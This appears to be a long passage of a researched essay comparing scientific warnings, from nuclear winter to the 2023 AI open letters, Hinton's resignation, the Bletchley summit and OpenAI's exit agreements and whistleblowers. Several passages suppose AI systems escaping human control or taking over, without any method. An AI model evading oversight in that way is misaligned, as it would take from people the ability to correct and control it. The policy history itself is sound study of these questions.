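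The defence authorization act for 1985, which became law in October 1984, had already required the Department of Defense to report on nuclear winter. In March 1985 the department accepted that one might happen, but found no reason to change its plans. Representative Timothy Wirth replied that the United States should build fewer weapons. When Sagan debated Richard Perle, a senior defence official, Perle said that an effective deterrent was the best protection against nuclear winter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. The two could agree on the climate and still disagree about weapons, because Sagan's research could not settle whether the prospect of ruin on both sides made the arsenals too dangerous to keep or made war so unattractive that the arsenals should be left alone.

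The best evidence of influence on the Soviet side comes from Mikhail Gorbachev. In Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what’s rotten in Russia* (2000), he recalled that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. He said this fifteen years after taking power, as the head of an environmental organisation, and in the same answer he discussed damage to nature. Records from the time would be stronger evidence, but American intelligence analysts wrote in 1984 that Soviet leaders' private views of nuclear winter were "not known", according to The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*.

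Gorbachev had many other reasons to reduce arsenals, including a weak economy and the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons before Sagan's article, and three weeks after it appeared, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that some 100 million Americans watched. The treaties that followed also cut arsenals much less than Sagan had proposed. He wanted them reduced to a small percentage of their 1983 size, but the 1991 agreement allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. The prospect of nuclear winter may have strengthened Gorbachev's resolve, but nobody has identified a weapon that either government gave up because of it.

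### Testing a prediction that nobody wants to test

After the Cold War, research almost stopped until 2007, when several of the original scientists began modelling a war between India and Pakistan. In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues estimated that famine after such a war could kill more than two billion people, and that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion. IPPNW's *Nuclear Famine* (2022), a summary by a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, stresses that the smaller war would use less than a twentieth of the world's arsenal. The modern models represent the atmosphere and the oceans far better than the 1983 one did, but researchers still have to specify how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises.

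Researchers at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves in 2018 and found that most of the soot from an Indian-Pakistani war would stay too low to cool the planet much. Ross points out that university scientists have long predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. He suspects the laboratories of protecting their interest in nuclear weapons. He may be right, but many of the university scientists want disarmament, and knowing either group's motives doesn't help estimate how much soot a burning city would produce.

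Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), included no modelling of its own and endorsed neither camp. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer fits today's stockpiles, and proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations. According to Ross, the studies it reviewed largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cause substantial cooling, but disagree about whether the soot would get there.

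The committee also warned that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. If estimates of how much material burns, how much of it becomes soot, and how much of the soot reaches the stratosphere could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, the amount of soot affecting the climate could be anywhere from one-eighth of the central estimate to eight times as much. Rowland's prediction also depended on a chain of estimates, and his numbers changed considerably between 1976 and 1984. But chemists could send instruments into the stratosphere to look for CFCs and chlorine monoxide, and eventually measure the ozone itself, which made errors in the chain matter much less.

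Researchers who have studied nuclear winter since Sagan can measure only events that resemble parts of a nuclear war. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in western Canada rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months as sunlight warmed it, so the lifting effect is real. But those were forest fires, and the National Academies committee thought that even historical city fires might be poor guides, because building materials and fire safety have changed. Warnings about AI fall between Rowland's case and Sagan's. Researchers can test present systems for dangerous behaviour, much as chemists could look for chlorine, but if they observed a superintelligence escaping human control, it would be too late to prevent it.

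A United Nations panel plans to publish its own assessment of nuclear war in 2027, and the National Academies committee wants several research groups to run the same scenarios through different models. Researchers can use such comparisons to find out why the models disagree, but not to detect a mistake about burning cities that all the models share.

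## The open letters of 2023 and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google

Between late March and the end of May 2023, AI researchers and executives issued three public warnings. The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. Rowland and Sagan had atmospheric models to support their warnings, but there was no agreed way to calculate the chance that AI would escape human control, so the public had to rely much more on who was speaking.

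### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. The letter also listed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic material, and liability for harm.

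The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. It leaked early, and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to it. On 29 March Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories and led with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, neither of whom is an AI researcher. The total eventually reached 31,810.

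The institute cited the Asilomar conference as a precedent and said it was likewise asking something of "a very small pool of actors". But the biologists who requested a halt in 1974 were doing the experiments themselves, whereas the heads of the leading AI labs did not sign the 2023 letter. Some signatories ran smaller AI companies, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, and Musk had incorporated a competitor to OpenAI that same month. A pause by the leading labs would have done them little harm and might have helped them, so signing was not obviously against their own interest. In response to a similar worry about foreign rivals, the institute said six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

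Many signatories did not hold the view newspapers attributed to them. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023) and interviewed those who agreed to talk. Relatively few feared that AI would soon threaten humanity. A larger worry was how fast Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were competing, and many interviewees doubted that a pause would happen. Early signatories who give interviews may not be typical of all 31,810, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many experts expected a catastrophe.

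By late September no leading lab had announced a pause and no government had ordered one. Altman had complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. For part of the six months, his company may therefore have been doing roughly what the letter asked, though for its own reasons. On the letter's first anniversary, the institute noted that companies had instead invested enormous sums in facilities for training larger models.

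### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had resigned from Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade (CNN, *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*). He had not signed the pause letter, because he did not want to criticise AI companies publicly while working for one. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023).

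Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for research on neural networks. MIT Sloan singles out his work on back-propagation, which trains a network by working backwards from its errors to correct its connections. On WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* said Hinton was important because he had kept working on neural networks when nobody thought they would succeed, and had turned out to be right.

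The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) said that sounding the alarm about AI had become a popular pastime, taken up by Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, but that the concerns of insiders such as Hinton were getting particular attention.

Hinton's resignation was not strong evidence of his sincerity, because he might have retired soon anyway. He was 75 and told *MIT Technology Review* that he was getting too old for technical work with a lot of detail to remember, according to the extracts in *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review*. His remarks about his own career were better evidence. He told the *Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and few people would invent such a regret to advertise a former employer's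 products. He had also changed his mind after long believing that computer models were much less powerful than the brain.

Hinton was an authority on how neural networks learn and how they compare with brains. His expertise was less useful for judging when machines would surpass people, whether such machines would try to take control, and whether governments could cooperate to prevent it. His record as a forecaster was mixed. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously read scans better than they did within five years. Seven years later, hospitals still wanted radiologists. He was more careful in May 2023, when he guessed that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years but said he had little confidence in that estimate.

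Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with both of them. He refused to sign the pause letter because he rejected its premise. He thought it was too early to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe when nobody yet had even a basic design for an AI as intelligent as a dog. The three disagreed about whether systems like GPT-4 were most of the way to general intelligence or largely irrelevant to reaching it. A politician could not settle this by deferring to the most eminent expert, since all three had won the same prize for much the same research. LeCun also had an employer with an interest in the answer, which Hinton no longer did, and this is a reason to examine LeCun's argument closely, though it does not make him wrong.

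### The one-sentence statement

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The 22-word statement calls for making it a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", which it classes with pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, who in 2020 had co-written a warning about false alarms and politicised debate, had suggested a single sentence that people could sign even if they disagreed about other things.

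It served that purpose well. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran the labs that the pause letter's signers had wanted to stop. So did professors at Chinese universities, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff verified each signatory by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta had signed.

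The sentence includes no date, probability or specific legal proposal, which is partly why so many people could agree to it. A chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger model without contradicting himself. The organisers had the limited goal of showing experts how many of their peers took the danger seriously, and the forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme. The statement probably succeeded, since after May 2023 it was hard to claim that no serious researcher worried about extinction.

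Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that people should be having the conversations nuclear scientists had before the creation of the atomic bomb. The comparison is less encouraging than he may have intended, since the scientists who privately advised against dropping the bomb on a city in 1945 failed to prevent it.

### Did attention change?

Attention to AI rose sharply in 2023, but most of the available counts do not separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of new AI products. Stanford University's AI Index found 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74%. However, 2023 was also ChatGPT's first full year on the market, and the total includes mentions by legislators who praised AI in hospitals as well as by those who feared extinction.

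Opinion polls have the same problem. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that 37% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2021 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and that the figure was 52% in June 2026. Pew's figure had already risen from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Those eight months included the spread of ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4 as well as all three warnings, so the polls can't isolate the effect of the warnings. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. That poll was taken before the center's statement appeared, so the statement can't have influenced it, though the pause letter or Hinton might have.

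The Swedish opinion pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues collected are more useful because they have dates. The number of articles began to rise in January 2023, nearly three months before the pause letter. On 18 February, *Göteborgs-Posten* published an article accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity, and six days later it published a reply whose title said that scaremongering about AI hid the real problems. Both sides of the argument that followed the pause letter had therefore appeared in print in Sweden a month before it, when the news was about ChatGPT.

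Long-term risk also remained a minority subject, central to the argument of only 11 of the 74 pieces, compared with 31 for short-term risk. None of the 11 were by politicians or computer scientists. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists wrote most of them, and one mathematician wrote four. If the warnings of 2023 had come to dominate the Swedish debate, there should have been more articles on long-term risk, by a wider range of authors. However, the collection stopped in October 2023 and may have missed a slow effect.

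English-language news coverage shows a similar pattern. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered articles about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Two of the researchers first classified 1,060 examples by hand for comparison. The team then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that described some harm and to classify the harms. An article could fall into several categories.

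| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, but seven times as many mentioned societal risks. The model made many mistakes, though it found at least 70% of the examples the researchers had put in each of these categories. Even if it missed 30% of all the articles that mentioned existential risk, the true share would be only about 10%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely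 because of paywalls, so some leading newspapers may be missing.

These percentages pool almost three years, so a burst of extinction stories in the spring of 2023 would barely affect the average. They do show that such stories did not take over AI coverage for long. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries and also finds that socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social and economic harm.

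The counts suggest that ChatGPT made AI a major subject and that the warnings changed the focus of a modest part of the coverage. Journalists would have written about GPT-4 without the pause letter, but without the warnings they would probably have written less about extinction, because few people with Hinton's standing had given them a reason to in the previous months.

### Britain and the Bletchley summit

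Some of the government decisions of 2023 came before the warnings, and others came after them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Mid-March 2023 | The British government announces a taskforce on large AI models |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March | Newspapers report the pause letter |
| 1 May | Hinton's departure becomes public |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
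| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

On the day the newspapers reported the pause letter, the British government happened to publish its plans for AI, which proposed no new law and left the subject to existing regulators. Eight weeks later, Sunak met the heads of the three labs, and the official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. He then shared the one-sentence statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In a speech on 26 October he read the statement aloud, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the danger at present.

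This is unusually direct evidence that a warning reached the head of a government. Ministers had announced the taskforce in mid-March, before the letters, to build British capability in AI, so the letters did not prompt its creation. In June Sunak chose as its chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter and published an essay against the race to build "God-like AI". Under Hogarth the taskforce concentrated instead on testing models for dangerous abilities, and in November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

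Sunak also wanted Britain to be a leader in technology, and a summit would bring foreign ministers and famous executives to a country with few large AI companies. That ambition explains why Britain offered to host one. Hearing about the danger privately from three chief executives may also have moved him more than reading about it on Twitter. The warnings most likely determined the summit's subject, since without them he might well have held a conference on AI and growth.

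At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test new models, and participants commissioned a scientific report led by Bengio. None of this legally bound companies. Britain's AI Safety Institute has lasted longest. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute the following year. This fits Downs's argument that agencies founded during a burst of public alarm tend to outlast it.

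### The Senate and the executive order

American senators were interested in the risks of AI, but often in risks other than extinction. When Altman testified on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his old remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman had been thinking of jobs. Altman asked for an agency to license the most capable models. In July Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified before the same subcommittee, and in September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme, which Congress did not pass.

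Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had started work on AI legislation in April. In June, Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked him to hold public hearings. He instead held nine "AI Insight Forums" that autumn, all closed to the public and the press. The eighth was partly about "doomsday scenarios". Hickok and Rotenberg say that technology executives got extraordinary access, and that the resulting report stressed new funding but included little about safeguards. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data all failed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because neither journalists nor voters could see why a law was needed.

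They may be right, but the Judiciary subcommittee held public hearings in the same months, with well-known witnesses and plenty of coverage, and its proposal also failed. Rotenberg had signed the pause letter, and his organisation asked the Federal Trade Commission that same week to stop new releases of GPT, so he was also explaining his own side's failure.

Biden's executive order of 30 October was the most substantial American decision on AI that year. It required companies to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times what outsiders estimated for GPT-4, and to report very large computing clusters. It also told the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on marking AI-generated content. The pause letter had asked for tracking and watermarks, but such ideas were already circulating in Washington, so the resemblance is only weak evidence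 that the letter influenced the order.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, helped prepare the order, but his account of it hardly mentions researchers. He told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had been alarmed by software that could clone a voice from a three-second recording. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain at Camp David, which Reed said gave him more to worry about. Reed was telling an anecdote, not giving a full history of the order, and Biden's staff had certainly heard from researchers. Still, his focus on demonstrations and a film suggests that the letters may not have been decisive.

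President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies had been reporting under it for about a year. He could end the requirement on his own because Congress had not made it law.

### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru and others argued that speculation about the future drew attention away from people AI was already harming. *Nature* made the same case in a June editorial. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes critics' complaints that talk of extinction diverted money and regulators' time, recruited students for the companies causing the harm, and reflected the priorities of a rich and fairly uniform group with little to fear from a biased hiring program. Researchers on the other side replied that their critics dismissed the danger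 without sound arguments, and that fixing today's algorithms will be futile if AI does escape control.

Both nonprofits denied that anyone had to choose. The institute pointed to its support for European rules on present-day AI, and Hendrycks said that societies could manage several risks at once. Bristow and colleagues agree that the two camps support many of the same policies. They trace much of the quarrel to a factual disagreement about how likely anyone is to build an AI that people cannot control. Someone who thinks this is almost impossible will consider money spent on preventing it wasted.

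Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract the public from the harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Every group was much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

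The experiments are good evidence against the claim that ordinary readers can worry about only one danger at a time. They don't resolve the complaint about regulators and funders, because committee time is scarce, while a survey participant can rate two dangers as serious without having to choose between them. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to months of coverage.

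Governments' actions in 2023 only partly support the critics. The Bletchley summit concentrated on the most capable future models, but Biden's order had long sections on discrimination, workers and privacy. The distraction argument had evidently reached the White House too. In a London speech during the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris described an elderly man who loses his health care because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

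### Whose interests the warnings served

When the one-sentence statement came out, the Los Angeles Times asked in its headline whether it was a marketing ploy (*Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, 2023). It is reasonable to suspect this of the executives who signed, and critics could also fairly suspect Altman of seeking regulatory capture when he asked for a licensing agency. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation around the world.

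Commercial self-interest explains the academics' warnings less well. Bengio and Russell did not run frontier labs, and Hinton had just left one. If alarm were simply good business, Meta's leaders should have wanted to sign too, and LeCun should not have spent the year ridiculing the idea. Some companies may still have profited from the warning, even though most signatories meant it sincerely. Legislators can guard against this by judging each proposed rule by whom it would burden, because a sincere professor and a self-interested executive who signed the same statement are unlikely to want the same licensing law.

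In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and signed the one-sentence statement. Critics told *Politico* that the fellows were steering Congress towards a focus on distant catastrophes and licensing rules that would suit the leading labs. Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that the programme existed to bring technical knowledge into government and did not promote particular policies.

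Two months later, *Politico* found that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to fund another group of AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Outside organisations have paid for science fellows in Congress since the 1970s, because congressional offices cannot afford many experts. Neither report identified a law that the fellows had brought about, and Congress passed no major AI law that year. A single funder can still have influence before any vote by affecting which experts a senator's staff know.

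The fellowships also make it harder to tell how much the letters influenced policymakers. If a senator mentioned loss of control in the autumn of 2023, the idea might have come from Hinton on television, a constituent who had tried ChatGPT, or a fellow in a nearby office who had been writing memos since before the pause letter.

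## The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, and the forecast AI 2027

The open letters of 2023 relied on well-known names because the signatories had little evidence that wasn't already public. In 2024 several less famous researchers left OpenAI, and former employees gave a journalist documents showing how the company kept departing employees quiet. One of the researchers who left, Daniel Kokotajlo, later tried to influence policy with a detailed forecast that the vice president of the United States said he had read.

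### Who left, and why

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, according to CNBC. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. Both announced in the same week of May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI broke up the team.

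Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do. Leike at first posted only that he had resigned. A few days later he said that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that safety had come second to new products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He joined Anthropic, another AI company, before the end of the month.

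| Researcher | Left OpenAI | How | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February 2024 | Resigned | None at first; later, lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024 | Dismissed | OpenAI alleged a leak; he blames his complaints about security |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Resigned | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AGI approached |
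| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Resigned | Disagreed with the company's priorities |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Resigned | Wanted to publish more freely |
| Steven Adler | November 2024 | Resigned | Said in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him |

Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike resigned in protest, although Saunders did not say so for months. Brundage's departure was closer to an ordinary change of job. He had advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, and wrote that neither was, but he left mainly to study the subject independently. Adler criticised the race between companies more than he criticised OpenAI.

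The reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal is still disputed. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says he sent the board a memo about OpenAI's poor security after a serious security incident. He says the company reprimanded him, then looked for an excuse to fire him and chose a leak that he says contained nothing secret. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Aschenbrenner then published a long essay predicting superintelligence and started an investment fund, which gave him a financial interest in people believing his forecast.

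In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his estimate doesn't show how many people left in protest. In May, *OpenAI*, by thezvi, had named seven safety researchers who had left in the previous six months, including two whom OpenAI had fired.

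### Shares in exchange for silence

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay was equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's property, over time. Because OpenAI was private, employees could sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale, called a tender offer. Investors valued the company at about $80 billion in spring 2024, and many of the employees who left held equity worth millions.

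Departing employees received an agreement that combined a release (a promise not to bring legal claims) with a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI. They could not reveal that the agreement existed. According to Vox, employees had 60 days to sign the release or lose their vested equity, and in two cases the offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative repeated that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then told him that he would be excluded from future tender offers, which would have left him with equity he could not sell.

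Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they were afraid to speak. After Saunders resigned in February, he answered "no comment" when people asked why. Readers of an online forum asked him, in *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*, whether he had agreed to keep quiet.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. In replies to a forum user, simeon_c, who wanted donors to compensate Kokotajlo, he said the equity he expected to lose was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. *The New York Times* later put its value at about $1.7 million. He said he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in future, though he didn't yet know what he would say, and that media attention scared him a bit. These remarks suggest he wasn't looking for fame. He did not have to forfeit the equity in the end, but his refusal was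 still a costly signal because he had expected to lose it.

Piper (2024) revealed the agreement on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, after seeing a copy, and reported Kokotajlo's refusal. Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published leaked documents, including papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity or block its sale. He may not have read every clause, but his signature made his claim of ignorance much harder to believe.

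On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the ban, except where it also bound the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI released most of its former employees.

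OpenAI's leaders said they had already been fixing the problem. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, though it dated from 2019. The company might therefore have changed the form for future leavers anyway. But Altman's first apology only invited worried former employees to contact him. The general release came six days after the first article and one day after the leaked documents, and OpenAI apologised for not making the change sooner. That timing is hard to explain without the disclosures, which had a clearer effect on a company's actions than any earlier warning about AI.

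The change did not remove every pressure to keep quiet. OpenAI said that former employees had been able to sell their equity on equal terms and that it expected this to continue, but it did not promise never to exclude a critic from a tender offer. One former employee found that the release did not clearly allow him to mention the old agreement, and he had to ask the company's permission to talk about it. Even without a threat, people who leave a private company have reason to avoid harming it while they cannot sell. In Fortune (2026), a researcher who had recently left OpenAI to start his own company said he was stressing about his locked-up equity, which was a huge proportion of his net worth.

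### Which allegations outsiders could check

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger that the public did not know about. The former employees who gave Vox the exit agreements meet this definition, and nobody had to take their word for it, because the documents were signed. This gave their disclosure a great advantage over a warning about future catastrophe, which the audience can judge only by who is giving it.

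Other allegations were harder to confirm. Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that some employees believed Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper review. Platformer noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. Microsoft later admitted to the *Times* that it had shown some users results from an early version that a joint safety board had not reviewed. The admission supports Kokotajlo's claim, but it drew far less attention than the denial, and the test caused no known disaster.

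Leike's complaint that his team had struggled to get computing power was consistent with later reporting that OpenAI never gave the team what it had promised. His broader claim that the company had neglected safety was a judgment he was well placed to make, but a colleague with different priorities could look at the same budget and disagree.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies knew much more about the risks than they had to tell governments, and that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet subject to any law. They asked companies to accept four principles:

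1. A company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish critics through their vested equity.
2. It will create an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against those who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

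The fourth principle was the most far-reaching. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. The signatories accepted that employees should first use a proper anonymous channel if one existed, but wanted them to be free to go to the public until then. Companies had reason to resist this, since an employee could misjudge what counted as a serious risk and the disclosure could not be undone.

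Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI. Four still did, and all four signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, but their authority mattered little here, unlike in the letters of 2023, because the exit agreements had just shown why employees might want protection.

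OpenAI had met most of the first demand twelve days before the letter appeared, so the letter did not cause that change. The company answered the signatories by citing an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns. These steps partly meet the second and third demands, though employees who use a company-run hotline still have to trust the company. No leading lab appears to have accepted the fourth demand. Some American states have since passed laws that protect certain employees who report serious risks.

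### From the Senate hearing to a stalled bill

In July 2024 former employees, as anonymous whistleblowers, also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long interest in whistleblowers, received a copy of their request. Grassley (2024) then asked OpenAI to show by 15 August whether it had removed the restrictive terms.

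On 17 September a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard four insiders under oath: Saunders, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, and two people who had worked at Google and Meta. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The company or an investigator could check this specific claim about the past, and he risked prosecution if he knowingly lied. His statement that AGI might plausibly arrive in as little as three years, which would be September 2027, was only an opinion.

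One of his examples described real progress but would have given senators an exaggerated idea of it. He told them that OpenAI's new model had gone from failing to qualify for a prestigious programming competition to winning a gold medal. According to OpenAI's announcement, a version of the model scored near the middle of the field under the contest's rules and reached the gold-medal standard only when allowed 10,000 attempts at each problem instead of 50.

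Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that the executives who had testified before always seemed to have a large financial interest in their rosy predictions, and that these witnesses had less of one (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Toner said that many people inside the companies thought AGI could come within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three, while outsiders tended to dismiss such talk as science fiction or marketing. She asked for six fairly modest measures, including outside audits and better protection for whistleblowers. Saunders asked for third-party testing and praised Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 licensing proposal, which Congress has not passed.

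Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, with Hawley among its co-sponsors. It would forbid employers to punish current and former workers who report a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) gives restrictive exit agreements as a reason for the bill. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill would also cover contractors, and workers would need only to act in good faith, not to prove that anyone had broken the law. The "Right to Warn" signatories had complained that existing law lacked such protection. The bill would also protect reports of security failures like those Saunders described.

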